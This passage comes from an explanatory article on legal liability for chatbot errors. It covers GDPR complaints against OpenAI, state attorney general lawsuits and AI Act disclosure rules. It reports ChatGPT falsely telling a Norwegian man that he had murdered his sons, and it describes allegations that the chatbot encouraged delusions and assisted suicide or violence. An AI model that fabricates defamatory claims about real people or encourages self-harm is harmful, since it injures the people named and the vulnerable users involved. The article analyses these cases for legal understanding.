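If Walters had sued for an injunction in Munich, his lack of evidence about OpenAI's safeguards would not have defeated his claim. But German courts also consider the circumstances in which a reader encounters a statement, so ChatGPT's warning that it couldn't open the document might still have helped OpenAI. The two legal systems may therefore differ more in what a victim has to prove than in how they interpret a warning.

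If the publishers had sued in Georgia, they would have had better evidence of fault than Walters did, because Google was still displaying similar accusations eight days after they complained. A warning shown before an error doesn't excuse a company for ignoring a complaint about that error.

### noyb's complaints about inaccurate personal data

The Munich publishers couldn't use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, because it protects people and not companies. A person can bring a claim under it even if nobody believed the false statement. The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data.

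The Austrian privacy group noyb has used this rule against OpenAI twice. In April 2024 it complained to Austria's data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date, and that it couldn't block it in response to prompts containing the person's name without blocking everything else about that person.

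The second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned a much more serious error. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT about himself, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The answer also included his real hometown and the correct number and sex of his children, which would have made the false claim more believable to anyone who knew him slightly.

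noyb argues that OpenAI can't comply with a duty to be accurate by telling users that it may not be. OpenAI responded that it was reviewing the complaint and working to reduce hallucinations, and that the answer came from a version of ChatGPT that had since gained web search. Search would probably correct the answer about Holmen, who became well known because of his complaint. It would do less for someone with no reliable web page about them.

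In May 2024, a task force of European data protection authorities took a position close to noyb's. It concluded that warnings about ChatGPT's limitations help with transparency but aren't enough to satisfy the accuracy rule. This is the regulators' interpretation, not a decision against OpenAI.

It is harder to determine what OpenAI would have to correct. A language model may give a different birthday for the same person each time, whereas a database has an entry that someone can change. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in July 2024 that a language model doesn't store personal data, although its output can contain it. On that view, OpenAI would have to prevent the false answer, and blocking might be the only reliable way to do so. No decision on the accuracy claim in either complaint had surfaced by early December 2026.

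### The state attorneys general

Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida filed its own suit in June. They allege that OpenAI portrayed ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it wasn't, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). The alleged harms include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, and responses that assisted suicide or violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users and says it wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

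Most of this isn't about hallucination, because a chatbot can encourage a delusion without inventing a fact, and accurate information can help someone commit violence. The medical claims are more closely related to hallucination, since dangerous medical advice is often false.

The warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is a weak defense against these allegations because it advises users to check important information but doesn't warn parents that the product might harm a child. OpenAI's fuller warnings could help its defense if they described the relevant danger and users actually saw them. They could also hurt it by showing that the company knew of a risk its advertising left out.

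### Laws that require disclosure

The EU's AI Act requires developers to disclose limitations, but mostly to other businesses and to regulators. Since August 2025, companies that supply general-purpose models have had to document a model's capabilities and limitations for the businesses that build products on it. They must also keep technical documentation that regulators can request.

The requirements are more specific for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The supplier must state how accurate the system is, how it measured that accuracy, and what circumstances could make the system less accurate. The supplier puts this information in the instructions for the organization using the system, so an employer would receive it but an applicant might not. The EU originally set these rules to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed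 delaying them.

An ordinary chatbot isn't high-risk just because it can hallucinate, so the person using it may get none of this information. Patients likewise never saw the warning OpenAI gave to developers who used Whisper.

The Act's labeling rules require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and to mark certain AI-generated content. A label shows where a text came from, but readers must still judge how reliable it is. The Munich overview had the heading "Overview with AI", yet the judges found that users generally had no reason to check it.

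Grünecker suggests that a new EU code of practice on labeling AI content supports Google's side of the argument, because it focuses on transparency and managing risk instead of treating developers as authors of everything their models produce. But the firm acknowledges that the code isn't binding, and a rule about labeling content doesn't settle who must pay for false content or stop showing it. The Munich judges held that the AI Act leaves existing claims under national law intact.

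A few governments have considered requiring a warning about accuracy. India's information technology ministry issued an advisory in March 2024 telling companies to label output from undertested models as possibly unreliable, though the advisory's legal force is doubtful. In New York, Senate Bill S934, introduced in 2025, would require generative AI systems to display a conspicuous notice that their output may be inaccurate. The bill's current status is unclear. If it doesn't pass by the end of 2026, when the legislature's two-year session ends, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

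ChatGPT already displays roughly the notice that New York's bill would require, so the bill would matter more for products where the notice is hidden or missing. The bill could also help the companies it regulates, because after *Walters* a developer sued for defamation could cite the required notice as evidence that no reasonable reader would have taken its chatbot's answer as fact.
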